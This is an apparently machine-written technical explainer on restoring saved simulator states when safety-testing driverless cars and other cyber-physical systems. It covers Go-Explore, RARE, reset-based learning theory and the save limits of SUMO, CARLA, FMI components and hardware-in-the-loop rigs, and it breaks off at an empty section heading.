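# State restoration in safety testing, and what testers can do when a system cannot be reset to earlier states

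## What does it mean to restore an earlier state, and why would a tester want to?

State restoration means putting a system and its surroundings back into a saved earlier condition without re-running the steps that led there, as a player does when reloading a saved game. Safety testers use it to search for rare failures. If a simulated car has just come close to hitting a pedestrian, a tester can save that moment, return to it and try a hundred different continuations instead of starting each attempt on an empty street. Many simulators, live services and physical machines do not allow this, so testers also use substitutes: they repeat the recorded steps, train a controller to steer the system back, search on a copy that they can restore, or sample whole runs without trying to return to an earlier state.

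Testers need to restore earlier states because the failures that worry them most are hard to find by chance. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) note that testers often test a safety-critical system late in its development, when its makers have removed the common faults and the remaining failures can be extremely rare. A failure of a car or an aircraft also unfolds over time, so the search has to find a whole sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

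### The terms, on one driving example

A tester might check that a driverless car on a simulated city street meets the requirement that it must not hit a pedestrian. The driving software is the system under test. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the road, the other vehicles, the pedestrian, the weather and the simulated camera signal. The software follows a policy, a rule that picks an action (brake, steer, accelerate) from what it has observed. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, such as a crash, an arrival or a time limit. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error), Sutton and Barto (2018) write that a reset follows each episode, so that the next one begins independently of how the last one ended.

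In the set-up that Corso and colleagues formalise, the tester's search chooses disturbances (changes to the environment, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian changing pace), and the car responds with its own policy. So when a tester "replays the actions" that led to a near miss, those actions are usually the disturbances, not the car's own actions.

The state is all the information that, together with future inputs and randomness, determines what happens next. A Stanford AI Lab post on black-box safety validation gives the positions and velocities of all vehicles and pedestrians as an example for a driving scenario. These values describe the street, but restoring it often requires more information. If the software keeps a record of a pedestrian it detected two seconds ago, that record affects the next braking decision and is also part of the state.

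*Simulation*, a documentation page for MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, shows how much a full state can contain. The state includes positions, velocities, the internal activation of actuators, buffers of delayed signals, the clock, the current control inputs, and the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as a first guess. Two copies that share all of these produce identical steps. Omitting the accelerations barely changes the physics at first, but in many physical systems tiny differences grow exponentially, so two runs that should have matched soon diverge. The list covers only what is inside the simulator. If a separate program drives the simulation, the tester must save that program's memory separately.

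"Black box" has a broad and a narrow sense. Corso and colleagues use it broadly, for any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about. A large neural network is a black box in this sense, but a tester with access to the computer can still copy its memory and restore it later, without understanding any of it. A black box in the narrow sense does prevent restoration, because the tester can run and observe the system but cannot read or set its internal state.

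A tester may use the same simulated street for three different tasks. The survey calls the first falsification, which means searching for any sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A harder task is to find the most likely failure, given a model of how often each disturbance occurs in real traffic. The third is to estimate the failure probability, which is the share of ordinary runs, drawn from that same traffic model, that end in a crash. A single crash is enough for falsification but not for estimating the probability. A search that keeps returning to the worst moments produces crashes far more often than ordinary driving does, so its raw crash count is no guide to the real rate.

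### Restoring a state and resetting to the start

Almost every simulator can return to an initial state. Gymnasium's *Env*, the core class of a widely used Python interface for simulated environments, has four main methods, which advance the simulation by a step, reset it to an initial state, draw it and close it. None of them saves or loads a mid-episode state. A particular simulator may have its own way to do this, but a tester who has only the common interface can only reset to an initial state. MuJoCo can do both, with one function that returns the model to its reference configuration and another that writes a saved state into the simulation.

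Learning theorists treat the difference as one of access. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish among others these levels:

- In standard online learning, every episode begins at the start.
- With a local simulator, the learner may also go back to any state that it has already encountered and continue from there.
- With a generative model, the learner may ask what follows from any state at all, visited or not.

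State restoration is the middle level on the list. It has an advantage over the more powerful level below it, which lets the tester compose a state by hand. A restored state is one the search has already visited, so the simulated world can reach it. A state composed by hand may be impossible, such as one with a pedestrian in mid-stride on the car's bonnet, and a crash that starts from it would prove little.

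*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, the middle level lets an algorithm learn a good policy efficiently under much weaker assumptions than existing methods need when they must start every episode afresh. Part of the benefit comes from returning to one state many times and sampling what follows, which a tester can also do to see how often a given near miss turns into a crash. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that a learner given only a set of candidate policies can still need an impractical number of episodes to find one about as good as the best, even when it can return to any state it has seen. Both results are about learning to act well, so they apply to failure search only by analogy, but they suggest that restoring helps most when the search has some further guidance.

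Search methods differ in what they need from the simulator. According to the survey, general-purpose optimisers need only a safety score for each complete sequence of disturbances, and many reinforcement-learning methods need only to reset and step forward. Path-planning methods, which grow a tree of situations and extend its branches, mostly need to replay a segment exactly or set the simulator to a chosen state. This lets them reuse the part of a run that has already brought the car closer to failure, whereas the optimisers have to search over entire sequences.

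### Three ways back

To reuse part of a run, a search needs an archive of the states it has visited or of ways to reach them. Storing every state would be impractical because two moments that differ by a millimetre would count as two entries, so the search groups similar states into cells and keeps one entry for each. For the car, a cell might be all moments with the same vehicles in the same stretches of road. The best-known method of this kind is Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there and archives what is new. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues developed it for video games, and *Go-Explore* (2019) describes three ways to return to a cell.

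The easiest way to restore an earlier state is to load a saved copy of it. This takes no simulated steps, but the simulator must be able to save and load states, and the saved copy must be complete.

To return to an earlier state by replay, a tester resets the system to its initial state and repeats the recorded steps. This requires a record of the disturbances (or of the random seeds that generated them) and a system that always responds the same way to the same inputs, but not access to the internal state. Each return takes as many steps as reaching the state did the first time.

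The remaining way is to steer back with a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a target as input and chooses actions to reach it. Because the policy reacts to what happens on the way, it can cope with randomness that would make a replay of recorded actions miss the target. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of Go-Explore that returns this way. The tester must first train the policy, and its journeys back are no shorter than replay's and sometimes miss the target. In a safety test, the policy would steer mostly by choosing the disturbances, for instance by moving the other traffic until the street again looks as it did before the near miss.

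### A failure five stages deep

A numerical example shows the value of returning to an earlier state. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only after five things happen in order: a van stops where it hides the kerb, a cyclist draws level with the car and blocks its way round, the vehicle behind closes up, camera noise makes the software lose track of the pedestrian, and the pedestrian steps out. Each stage lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. Random disturbances produce a given stage about once in 100 tries, and an episode that misses any stage cannot end in the collision.

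A tester who starts afresh each time needs all five in a single run. The chance of that is (1/100)⁵, or 1 in 10¹⁰, so the search takes about 10¹⁰ episodes on average. Most episodes fail at the first stage, but even if the tester stops each one at its first miss, the search takes about 10¹² steps. A sizable test campaign of a million episodes would have one chance in 10,000 of finding the crash.

The search can instead save the state whenever it passes a stage and restore that state for the next try. A stage with a 1 in 100 chance of success takes 100 tries on average, so five stages take 500 tries. At 100 steps per try, that is 50,000 steps. The tries for each stage add up because the search keeps each success, whereas the chances multiply when one run has to pass every stage.

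If the simulator cannot load a saved state but responds identically to the same actions every time, the search still needs only 500 tries, but each try must first replay any earlier stages. A try at the first stage takes 100 steps, a try at the second takes 200, and so on up to 500 for the fifth. With 100 tries at each stage, the total is 100 × (100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500) = 150,000 steps, three times as many as with restoring.

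| How the search begins each try | Average number of tries | Simulated steps | Simulated driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh, with nothing kept | 10¹⁰ | about 10¹² | about 3,200 years |
| By restoring the last passed stage | 500 | 50,000 | 83 minutes |
| By perfect replay to the last passed stage | 500 | 150,000 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

A goal-conditioned policy that never missed and took equally short routes would match the replay figure, with the cost of its training on top.

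This idealised example favours the archive by assuming that every passed stage gets its own cell and that the search always continues from the newest one. If the search instead picks evenly among all its cells, only one try in five starts from the right place by the fifth stage, and the total rises to 1,500 tries, or 150,000 steps, even with restoring. A poor choice of cells raises the total further. If the archive puts the third stage in the same cell as the second, the search has to pass the third and fourth in a single try, which takes about 10,000 tries, or a million steps. In a real test, the tester has no list of the stages. Mhammedi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because a search has to explore to learn which states are worth revisiting, but it needs to know which states those are to explore efficiently.

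The search finds the crash after about 500 tries, but the crash still happens only once in 10¹⁰ ordinary runs. The tester could recover that figure here by multiplying the five pass rates, but only because the tries are random and the odds at each stage do not depend on how the search got there. Multilevel splitting, which estimates rare probabilities by copying and continuing the runs that come closest to failure, builds on the same multiplication.

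Most of the saving therefore comes from remembering a passed stage and returning to it by any means. This cuts the search from 10¹² steps to 150,000, and returning by restoring, which takes the fewest steps, cuts it further to 50,000. The threefold difference is specific to this example. For a chain of n equal stages, perfect replay takes (n + 1)/2 times as many steps as restoring, so the ratio grows linearly with the depth of the failure. With fifty stages it is about 25. That is still trivial compared with starting afresh, where every added stage multiplies the number of steps by 100, but it can mean that a test takes most of a month instead of finishing overnight.

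Real searches can resemble the fifty-stage case more than the five-stage one. In one set of runs on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues needed an average of 58 million game frames to finish the first level when they restored earlier states. They calculated that replaying the route from the start each time would have raised this to 1.5 billion, about 26 times more. The difference was this large because each burst of exploration lasted at most 100 actions, while the route to its starting point was far longer.

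## How much does restoring states help a search?

Most of the evidence comes from Go-Explore. Its gains are large, but they combine the effects of keeping an archive, returning to a state before exploring, and saving compute by loading a saved copy of that state. Only the last requires state restoration, so its effect has to be separated from the other two.

### The Go-Explore loop

Ecoffet and colleagues used Go-Explore to find high scores in Atari video games. The archive starts with one entry, the opening state of the game. The search then repeats this loop millions of times:

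1. It picks a cell at random, favouring cells that it has rarely visited. Each cell has the weight W = 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of bursts of exploration that have passed through it. A cell with 3 visits has a weight of 0.5 and a cell with 99 visits has a weight of 0.1, so the search picks the rarer one five times as often. No weight ever reaches zero.
2. It returns to the cell by loading the saved state.
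3. It takes up to 100 random actions. With a probability of 95% it repeats the previous action, which keeps the character moving in one direction.
4. It assigns every state on the way to a cell.
5. It updates the archive. A new cell goes in with its saved state, the actions that led there, the score and the length of the route. If the cell already exists, the new entry replaces the old one only if it has a higher score, or the same score by a shorter route.

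When the search finds a better route to a cell, it does not update the routes to the cells beyond it, because actions that worked from one state in a cell may fail from another state in the same cell.

Much depends on how the search forms cells. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each game frame to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades, and frames that looked the same at that size shared a cell. The 2021 version adjusts the picture size and the number of shades during the run. It tries candidate settings on a sample of recent frames and keeps the one with the best score:

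score = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells a setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells (their entropy divided by its maximum). The score discourages settings that give every frame its own cell, and also settings that put all frames in one cell, since nothing would ever count as new.

A designer can also define the cells by hand. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues used the character's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand. The mean final score rose about 40-fold, from 43,791 to 1,731,645. Both versions restored states and differed mainly in the cells and the selection weights built on them. A tester who can restore states therefore still has to decide which differences between states matter.

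The loop produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds identically every time. Ecoffet and colleagues add a training phase to get a policy that can handle randomness. They place the agent near the end of a recorded route and train it until it scores at least as well as the recording from there. They then move the starting point back, step by step, until the agent can play from the beginning. During training, the game replaces a quarter of the agent's actions with a repeat of the previous one. On most of the games, training took 10 billion frames, on top of 2 billion for each exploration run.

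A tester who only wants to find a failure can skip this phase, because the recorded route is already the result. But the search has to control the disturbances instead of the player's own moves, as it does in adaptations of Go-Explore to stress testing.

### Detachment and derailment

Before Go-Explore, the usual remedy for rare rewards was intrinsic motivation, which gives a learning agent a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute its weak results to two faults, which they call detachment and derailment.

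Detachment means losing track of a promising area. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, using up the bonuses along the way, then happens to wander into the eastern maze and explores all of it. By then, further training has overwritten what the network had learned about the route west, and no bonuses remain on that route to draw the agent back. The agent therefore loses track of the unexplored half of the western maze. An archive prevents this by keeping the entry for the edge of the explored area available.

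Derailment happens when an agent fails to return to a known state because of the randomness it needs to explore. Suppose a state is 500 steps from the start and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. No fixed rate of random actions then gives both a reliable return and thorough exploration. If the agent acts at random on 1% of steps, it reaches the state with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At a rate of 0.1%, it arrives 61% of the time, but then takes an average of only 0.1 random actions in 100 further steps of exploration.

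Go-Explore returns to an earlier state without deliberately adding randomness, and starts exploring only once it gets there, so exploratory actions can't derail the return. Loading a saved state skips the return steps altogether, but an exact replay of those steps would prevent derailment just as well.

### Results on Atari games and a robot arm

Ecoffet and colleagues' 2021 experiments centred on eleven Atari games that were known to be hard to explore, or on which the best published algorithms still scored below the average human. After the training phase, Go-Explore beat the average human score on all eleven. It beat the best earlier algorithm on ten and tied on the other, where both reached the maximum score. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best earlier algorithm had scored 11,618, about a quarter of what Go-Explore scored without hand-made cells. On Pitfall, Go-Explore scored 6,954, while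 no earlier algorithm had scored any points under the same noisy test conditions.

The robot experiment is closer to a failure search, because success is a single rare event that takes several stages to reach. A simulated arm has to pick up an object and put it on a target shelf, which is one of four, two of them behind latched doors. It gets a reward only when the object is on the target shelf. The cells record the rough position of the gripper, whether it touches or grasps the object, whether the object is on the target shelf and, if there is a door, how far the door and latch have moved.

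By restoring states and taking random actions, Go-Explore found a successful sequence within 20 million frames of exploration in all 200 runs. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and gave them a bonus for visiting rarely visited cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore. In 40 runs of 2 billion frames each, these agents never found a reward. They had the harder task of learning a policy, while Go-Explore at this stage only had to find one sequence that worked. But they also failed at the easier task, because they never reached the target shelf.

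Derailment probably explains much of the failure. Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of the comparison runs and found that in every one the agent had discovered how to grasp the object. But in 18 of them, it had reached the grasping stage at most a tenth as often as it had merely touched the object, even though grasping carried a high bonus. The agents could not reliably repeat a grasp they had found. This evidence is indirect, because grasping is also hard to learn for other reasons.

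### How much of the gain comes from restoring

The Atari and robot results do not measure the effect of restoring states by itself, because the competing algorithms also lacked an archive and a separate return step. A version of Go-Explore that returns to earlier states using a trained policy, instead of restoring them, also beat the earlier records on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, so restoring does not account for all of the method's advantage.

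The 2019 paper's comparison with replay is more direct. Ecoffet and colleagues used hand-made cells in these runs and calculated a 26-fold saving on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. This was their smallest figure, and the saving grew with every further level.

| Level completed | Frames with restoring | Calculated frames with replay | Ratio | Hours with restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 million | 1.5 billion | 26 | 0.9 |
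| 3 | 173 million | 12 billion | 69 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 305 million | 38 billion | 125 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 561 million | 139 billion | 248 | 70.4 |

The ratio grows roughly in proportion to depth, as in the driving example with its chain of equal stages. These are averages over the runs that completed each level, and only 38% of runs completed the tenth. The replay figures also assume that every replay would have worked, so they leave out the steps that failed replays would add in a system with any randomness.

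Between level 1 and level 10, the number of frames grows about tenfold but the running time grows almost 80-fold, because the program scans the whole archive whenever it selects cells and copies ever longer lists of actions. Ecoffet and colleagues describe better data structures that would remove much of this overhead. In a detailed driving simulator, where one step takes far more computation than an Atari frame, simulating the steps would probably take up most of the running time anyway, so the saving in time would be closer to the saving in steps.

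Restoring states can also lead a search to favor routes that work only by luck, a flaw that replay in a changing environment would expose. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. A search that restores states can send the robot between the cars. Whenever a lucky move gets the robot one cell further, the search saves that progress and never has to repeat the move. It ends up with a route through the traffic that no policy could follow reliably, and because this route is shorter, it overwrites the one over the overpass.

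That is a defect for training a robot but partly an advantage for testing, because a rare accident is itself a chain of unlucky events, and the search has shown that the chain is possible. But the search doesn't measure how unlikely the chain is. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running the search many times with different random seeds and checking which routes recur, although they did not test this.

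### Searching for faults in video games

Go-Explore found a software fault before anyone used the algorithm for testing. In Ecoffet and colleagues' 2019 experiments without hand-made cells, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room indefinitely after a particular sequence of actions, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. The researchers had to filter out these routes before training. Safety testers can expect the same problem, because a search that rewards near-crashes may find errors in the simulator's physics instead of errors in the driving software.

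*Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* describes using the method deliberately to find bugs. Large games often ship with places where players can fall through the floor or get stuck inside a wall. The game is the system under test, and the player's moves are the test inputs. The search groups positions less than a metre apart, returns to a promising position and takes random actions from there. Afterwards it compares the positions it reached with the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters should be able to walk. A position far from the mesh suggests a hole in the level, and a part of the mesh that the search never reached may be blocked.

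The researchers tested three maps. A small one, about 100 by 100 metres, had two planted bugs: a wall that players could climb and fall off, and a solid block they could enter. The search consistently found both within 200,000 steps, or about half an hour. On a city map of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres, it covered the navigation mesh in 10 million steps, or ten hours on one machine. Random exploration without returns and a learning agent with a novelty bonus both made little progress there.

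They also varied the starting point of each burst but kept the random exploration the same. Returning to randomly chosen visited positions covered far more ground than always restarting from the initial position. Favouring rarely visited positions, or positions close to unexplored parts of the mesh, did better still. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that going back helps a search for faults. It does not show how restoring compares with replay, because the runs used for comparison never returned to visited positions by either method.

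What the search found depended on where it returned to. When it aimed for unexplored parts of the mesh, which marks where designers expect players to go, it covered the mesh fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than when it favoured rarely visited positions. Many of the bugs are off the mesh, so a search that aims for the mesh can miss them.

Restoring states was also unusually easy in this setting. The 200,000 positions from the city map took up about 1 MB, so the archive probably held little more than coordinates. Coordinates describe nearly the full state of a character on a map where nothing else moves, but far less of the state of a car in traffic.

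### Restarting where safety is poor

Go-Explore restarts more often from cells it has rarely visited, which is reasonable when nothing else is known. A tester usually cares more about states where the system is likely to fail. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) use measured safety to decide where to restart. Their method, RARE, pauses training every 10,000 episodes to evaluate the policy from each state in an archive.

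To check a state, RARE restores it and runs the current policy many times to estimate the probability of reaching the goal. During training, the estimate must have at least a 95% chance of being within 0.05 of the true probability. About 740 runs per state are enough, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound.

RARE then focuses training on states with high regret, which is the gap between the best result it has recorded in similar states and the current result. One variant starts more episodes in these states, and the other gives experience from such episodes more weight when updating the policy.

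The main benchmark is Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall, even though its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. On an illustrative map, DQN, a standard algorithm that always starts from the starting line, learned a policy that reached the goal with probability 0.50. The probability was 0.65 for Go-Explore and 0.74 for RARE. RARE also did better than both on two complex maps, but the methods were about equal on a simpler one. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, Go-Explore and RARE both found the goal, but DQN never did.

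Several features of the comparison make it hard to say how much restoring contributed:

- Gros and colleagues average only over training runs in which the agent reached the goal at all, so the averages do not show how often training failed.
- Every method got the same number of training episodes, but RARE's evaluation runs came on top. On a map with 151 archived states, a single evaluation stage at 740 runs per state would take more than 100,000 runs, as many as all the training episodes together.
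- Their ablation removes regret and keeps restoring, so it measures only what regret adds.

The ablation is still useful to a tester. Gros and colleagues built a map with a narrow alley where even a perfect driver would often crash. When they ranked states by poor performance alone, training kept returning to the alley long after the policy had stopped improving there. When they ranked states by regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible performance, training moved on to other states.

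RARE's scores measure how well a newly trained policy drives, and a tester auditing a finished system cannot retrain it. The tester can still use RARE's evaluation step by restoring each archived state, running the fixed system from it many times and ranking the states by how often they lead to a crash. These estimates stay valid for the whole test because the system does not change, whereas RARE has to update its estimates as its policy improves.

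Regret carries over less directly because a fixed system has no better version of itself to compare with. The tester would need another standard, such as a second controller or a careful human driver started from the same state. The comparison would help separate crashes the system could have avoided from those that were already inevitable when the run began.

### What the theory guarantees

In experiments, restoring earlier states helped on particular games and maps. Theorists have asked which classes of problem become tractable when a learner can restore any state it has visited. A problem is tractable in this sense if the number of episodes needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with its size.

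The main positive result of Mhammedi and colleagues depends on two assumptions. The first is coverability, which limits how many essentially different situations the problem contains. Formally, there must be a single distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy reaches any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns to it. C can be small even if a camera could record endlessly many images of the same few situations. The second is that the learner starts with a set of candidate value functions, one of which correctly predicts the best achievable future reward for every action in every state.

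Under these assumptions their algorithm SimGolf finds a policy within ε of the best possible one. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the problem's parameters, the number of episodes grows as

H⁵ C² log(N/δ) / ε⁴

where H is the length of an episode, N is the number of candidate functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If episodes become twice as long, the bound rises 32-fold. For a learner that has to guess a sequence of two-way choices, the number of possible sequences would be squared.

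Restoring helps here because it lets the learner sample repeatedly from one state. Let y be the next reward plus the best predicted value afterwards. A candidate function g is correct if its prediction equals the average of y. If the learner sees only one continuation, the expected squared error is (g − E[y])² + Var(y). The second term comes from chance, so even a correct function appears wrong. If the learner restores the state and averages K continuations, that term shrinks to Var(y)/K. Earlier methods that could not restore states corrected for the variance by assuming a much richer set of candidate functions.

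As a result, learners can handle problems with distracting backgrounds, which theorists call exogenous block Markov decision processes. In these problems, a few hidden states determine what matters, but the observations also contain changing detail that the agent cannot influence, such as drifting clouds in a camera image. Earlier algorithms needed further restrictions, such as hidden states that change without randomness. SimGolf works without them if the learner has a set of candidate rules for reading the hidden state from an observation and one of those rules is right.

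Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that a learner that cannot restore states would fail under the same two assumptions, but they do not prove it. SimGolf needs an impractical amount of computation. Their second algorithm, RVFS, is computationally efficient but needs stronger assumptions. It keeps a small archive of states, runs its current policy from them, and adds a state wherever its value predictions turn out to be wrong. RARE uses a similar signal, among others, to choose states for its archive.

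Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied learners that have only a set of candidate policies and no value functions. The table combines their results with those of Mhammedi and colleagues.

| What the learner can do | What it is given or may assume | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore visited states | Coverability and a set of value functions that includes the best one | Polynomial, but with impractical computation |
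| Restore visited states | Stronger versions of both assumptions | Polynomial, with efficient computation |
| Restore visited states | Coverability and candidate policies only | Exponential in the worst case |
| Start from a supplied, well-spread set of states | Candidate policies only | Exponential in the worst case |
| Both restore and use the supplied starts | Candidate policies only, in a problem with few hidden states | Polynomial |

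The negative result for restoring uses a kind of combination lock. The learner makes H choices between two actions, and only one complete sequence earns a reward. An archive would normally make such a lock easy to solve, because the learner could save its position after each correct choice. In this version, each hidden state produces a different observation almost every time, so the learner cannot tell whether it is still on the right path or which states are worth restoring. A failure search has the same problem if neither its cells nor its safety score distinguish progress from a dead end.

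Supplied starting states are not enough on their own either. In the counterexample of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the supplied set includes states that the system can never reach. Their rewards exactly cancel those of the reachable states, so a learner gets no information from averages over the whole set. A learner that can also restore individual states can tell them apart by running the same actions repeatedly from each one.

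The nearest equivalent in safety testing would be a library of recorded traffic scenes together with a simulator that can save and load states. The library would supply dangerous situations that a search might take too long to find, and restoring states would let the tester examine each one separately. The counterexample is also a reason to check the library for scenes that could not occur on a real road.

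## Why can many simulators and real systems not be restored?

A tester can in principle restore a simulator that runs as one program on one computer by copying its memory. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) claim more broadly that "the inner state of any simulator can be saved and restored", but in practice a simulator's own save function may leave out part of the state. A safety test also usually involves more than the simulator. It may include driving software in a separate program, components from several suppliers or a real control unit. If the tester restores only some of these parts, the search continues from a state that looks like the saved one but may behave differently.

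### Where the state sits

In the driving example, the state at the moment of a near miss sits in at least seven places.

| Place | What it holds | What can happen if the tester does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Positions, speeds, contact forces | The car stops a little earlier or later |
| Random number generators | The current point in each random sequence | Sensor noise and pedestrians take a different course |
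| Background traffic | Other drivers' routes and intentions | A van that was about to pull out stays in its lane |
| Driving software | Tracked pedestrians, the planned path | The car has to detect the pedestrian again |
| Other programs | Messages in transit, images in graphics memory | The software receives an outdated image, or none |
| Hardware | A control unit's memory, temperatures, motor positions | The unit reacts to a situation that no longer exists |
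| People and outside services | A safety driver's attention, a map server's records | The tester usually has no way to put them back |

Some omissions, such as the state of the random number generator, do little harm. A tester who wants to try a hundred continuations of a near miss needs new random numbers each time, and needs the old ones only to reproduce a particular run. Losing the driving software's memory is worse. If the software has just lost its record of a pedestrian, the car may crash in a way that it never would on the road, or avoid a crash that an outdated record would have caused.

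### What three simulators save

SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, does not save the full simulation state by default. It leaves out the random number generators, so a reloaded simulation behaves differently from the original, according to SUMO's *SaveAndLoad* page. An option includes them, but this adds about 500 kilobytes per state, or roughly 50 gigabytes for an archive of 100,000 states. Using fewer generators reduces the size. A generator state saved on Windows does not load on Linux. Saving the people in the simulation requires another option, so a tester studying collisions with pedestrians has to switch on both.

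SUMO has no option to save the internal state of its lane-change model, or that of its car-following model if the chosen model has one. It also leaves out vehicles that have not yet set off, so the tester has to load the original input files along with the saved state. How much this matters depends on the failure. If a crash happens only when a van pulls out at a particular moment, the unsaved state of the lane-change model may determine whether the van does so.

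Genesis World, a physics simulator for robotics, can save much more. Its *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes a light snapshot and a full checkpoint. For rigid objects, the snapshot contains positions, velocities, accelerations and friction ratios. The checkpoint adds everything else that one step passes to the next, including control inputs, contacts and the solver's starting guesses. After loading a checkpoint, the simulation continues bit for bit as the original did.

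The light snapshot has some traps for a search that uses it as an archive entry:

- Loading it sets the simulated clock back to zero, which changes anything that depends on the time.
- It becomes the new initial state. A later plain reset returns to the near miss instead of the empty street, so episodes that should start afresh do not.
- Genesis World does not check that the snapshot fits the current scene, and a mismatch can silently corrupt the state.

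The full checkpoint avoids these problems, but loading it restarts the sensors, so a simulated camera with a built-in delay might give different readings for the first few steps. Like MuJoCo's saved state, the checkpoint also leaves out the memory of a separate controller.

CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has a recorder that is close to a save function. CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019) presents playback as a way to resume a simulation around interesting traffic situations. The recorder stores the positions of vehicles and pedestrians and the states of traffic lights. An extra setting adds velocities and physics controls. Testers can start playback at any point in the recording, and CARLA moves everything to its recorded position frame by frame.

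When playback ends, vehicles switch to autopilot and pedestrians stop, according to CARLA's *Recorder* page. A pedestrian who was stepping off the kerb freezes, which removes the danger the tester wanted to explore. The tester also has to return control of the car to the driving software, which has no record of the approach unless it has been processing sensor data throughout the playback.

A tester can instead rebuild the scene by hand. CARLA's *Python API reference* for version 0.9.10 lists commands that teleport a vehicle or pedestrian and set its speed. A new speed takes effect only two frames later, and forces such as friction then alter it. Background traffic is harder to rebuild. CARLA drives the other cars with a module called the traffic manager, and according to *Reproduction of Real-World Scenarios in CARLA* (2025), users can set only the start and destination of those cars. Even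 a reset does not clear everything, because reloading the world removes every vehicle and pedestrian but leaves existing traffic managers running.

### One component can block the rest

Many industrial simulations are co-simulations, in which several simulators run together and exchange values at regular intervals. The models of the brakes, battery and tyres may each come from a different supplier as a sealed component with its own solver. Sealing protects the supplier's know-how, but it also prevents the tester from adding a missing save function.

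Most such components follow the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard that more than 230 tools support. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines functions that copy and restore a component's entire internal state. The copy includes delay buffers, input values and internal status information, and it must be complete enough for the simulation to continue without further calls. Testers need these functions, but components don't have to support them. A tester may call them only if the component's description sets canGetAndSetFMUState to true, and writing the state to a file requires a second flag. The ordinary reset requires no flag, but it only returns the component to the state it had when first created.

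FMI has never required support for saving states. *Distributed Co-Simulation of Maritime Systems and Operations* (2017) notes that version 1.0 had no general way to go back further than the previous step and that version 2.0 made saving states optional. It is still optional in version 3.0. The general reason for optional features, according to the Modelica Association's *FMI 3.0 Implementers' Guide*, is that not every use needs them, although some depend on them.

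Few suppliers seem to have taken up the option, at least until recently. *COSTARICA estimator for rollback-less systems handling in iterative co-simulation algorithms* (Eguillon, Lacabanne and Tromeur-Dervout, 2022) says that industrial platforms rarely produce components that can repeat a step, and *MISSILES* (2022) describes the ability as very seldom available. Neither paper gives a count, and support may have improved since. In the forum thread *FMU export (FMI)*, a developer of the modelling tool OpenModelica wrote that the tool had recently gained the first of the two capabilities but not yet the second.

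A few such components are enough to block restoration, because every component has to go back to the same moment. If each of ten components independently has an 80% chance of supporting restoration, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Some accurate co-simulation methods repeat each time step until the components agree on the values they exchange, so each component has to be able to go back one step. Eguillon and colleagues propose a workaround for components that cannot. Their method builds a simplified linear model of the component's behaviour around the current moment. The co-simulation repeats the step with this model until the values settle, and the real component then takes the step once. This does not help much with a failure search, which has to go back hundreds of steps, because the real component still cannot go back and the linear model is accurate only near the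 moment it approximates.

### Real hardware in the test

Restoration is even harder when part of the system is physical. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real device such as a car's control unit receives simulated sensor signals, and its responses go back into the simulation. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger version in which a whole car drives on a roller bench while wheeled robots play the surrounding traffic. A tester can quickly reload an earlier state of the simulation, but that doesn't return the car's wheels to their earlier speed, cool its brakes or move the robots back.

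Access is slow even when the hardware is only a small chip. Testers usually read and control the chip through a debug probe, a cable connection to its internals. *EmbedFuzz* (2024) identifies this communication as an inherent limit on test speed, and adds that such tests scale poorly because each parallel test needs its own hardware and configuration.

A tester who has the chip's full design can save the state of its hardware and software together. *HardSnap* describes a system that does this on demand, either by simulating the hardware blocks in software or by loading their design into a reconfigurable chip. This suits a manufacturer or an open hardware project, but an outside auditor with a finished control unit usually doesn't have the design. Even with the design, a digital snapshot can't restore physical conditions such as brake temperature.

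### Saving the whole computer

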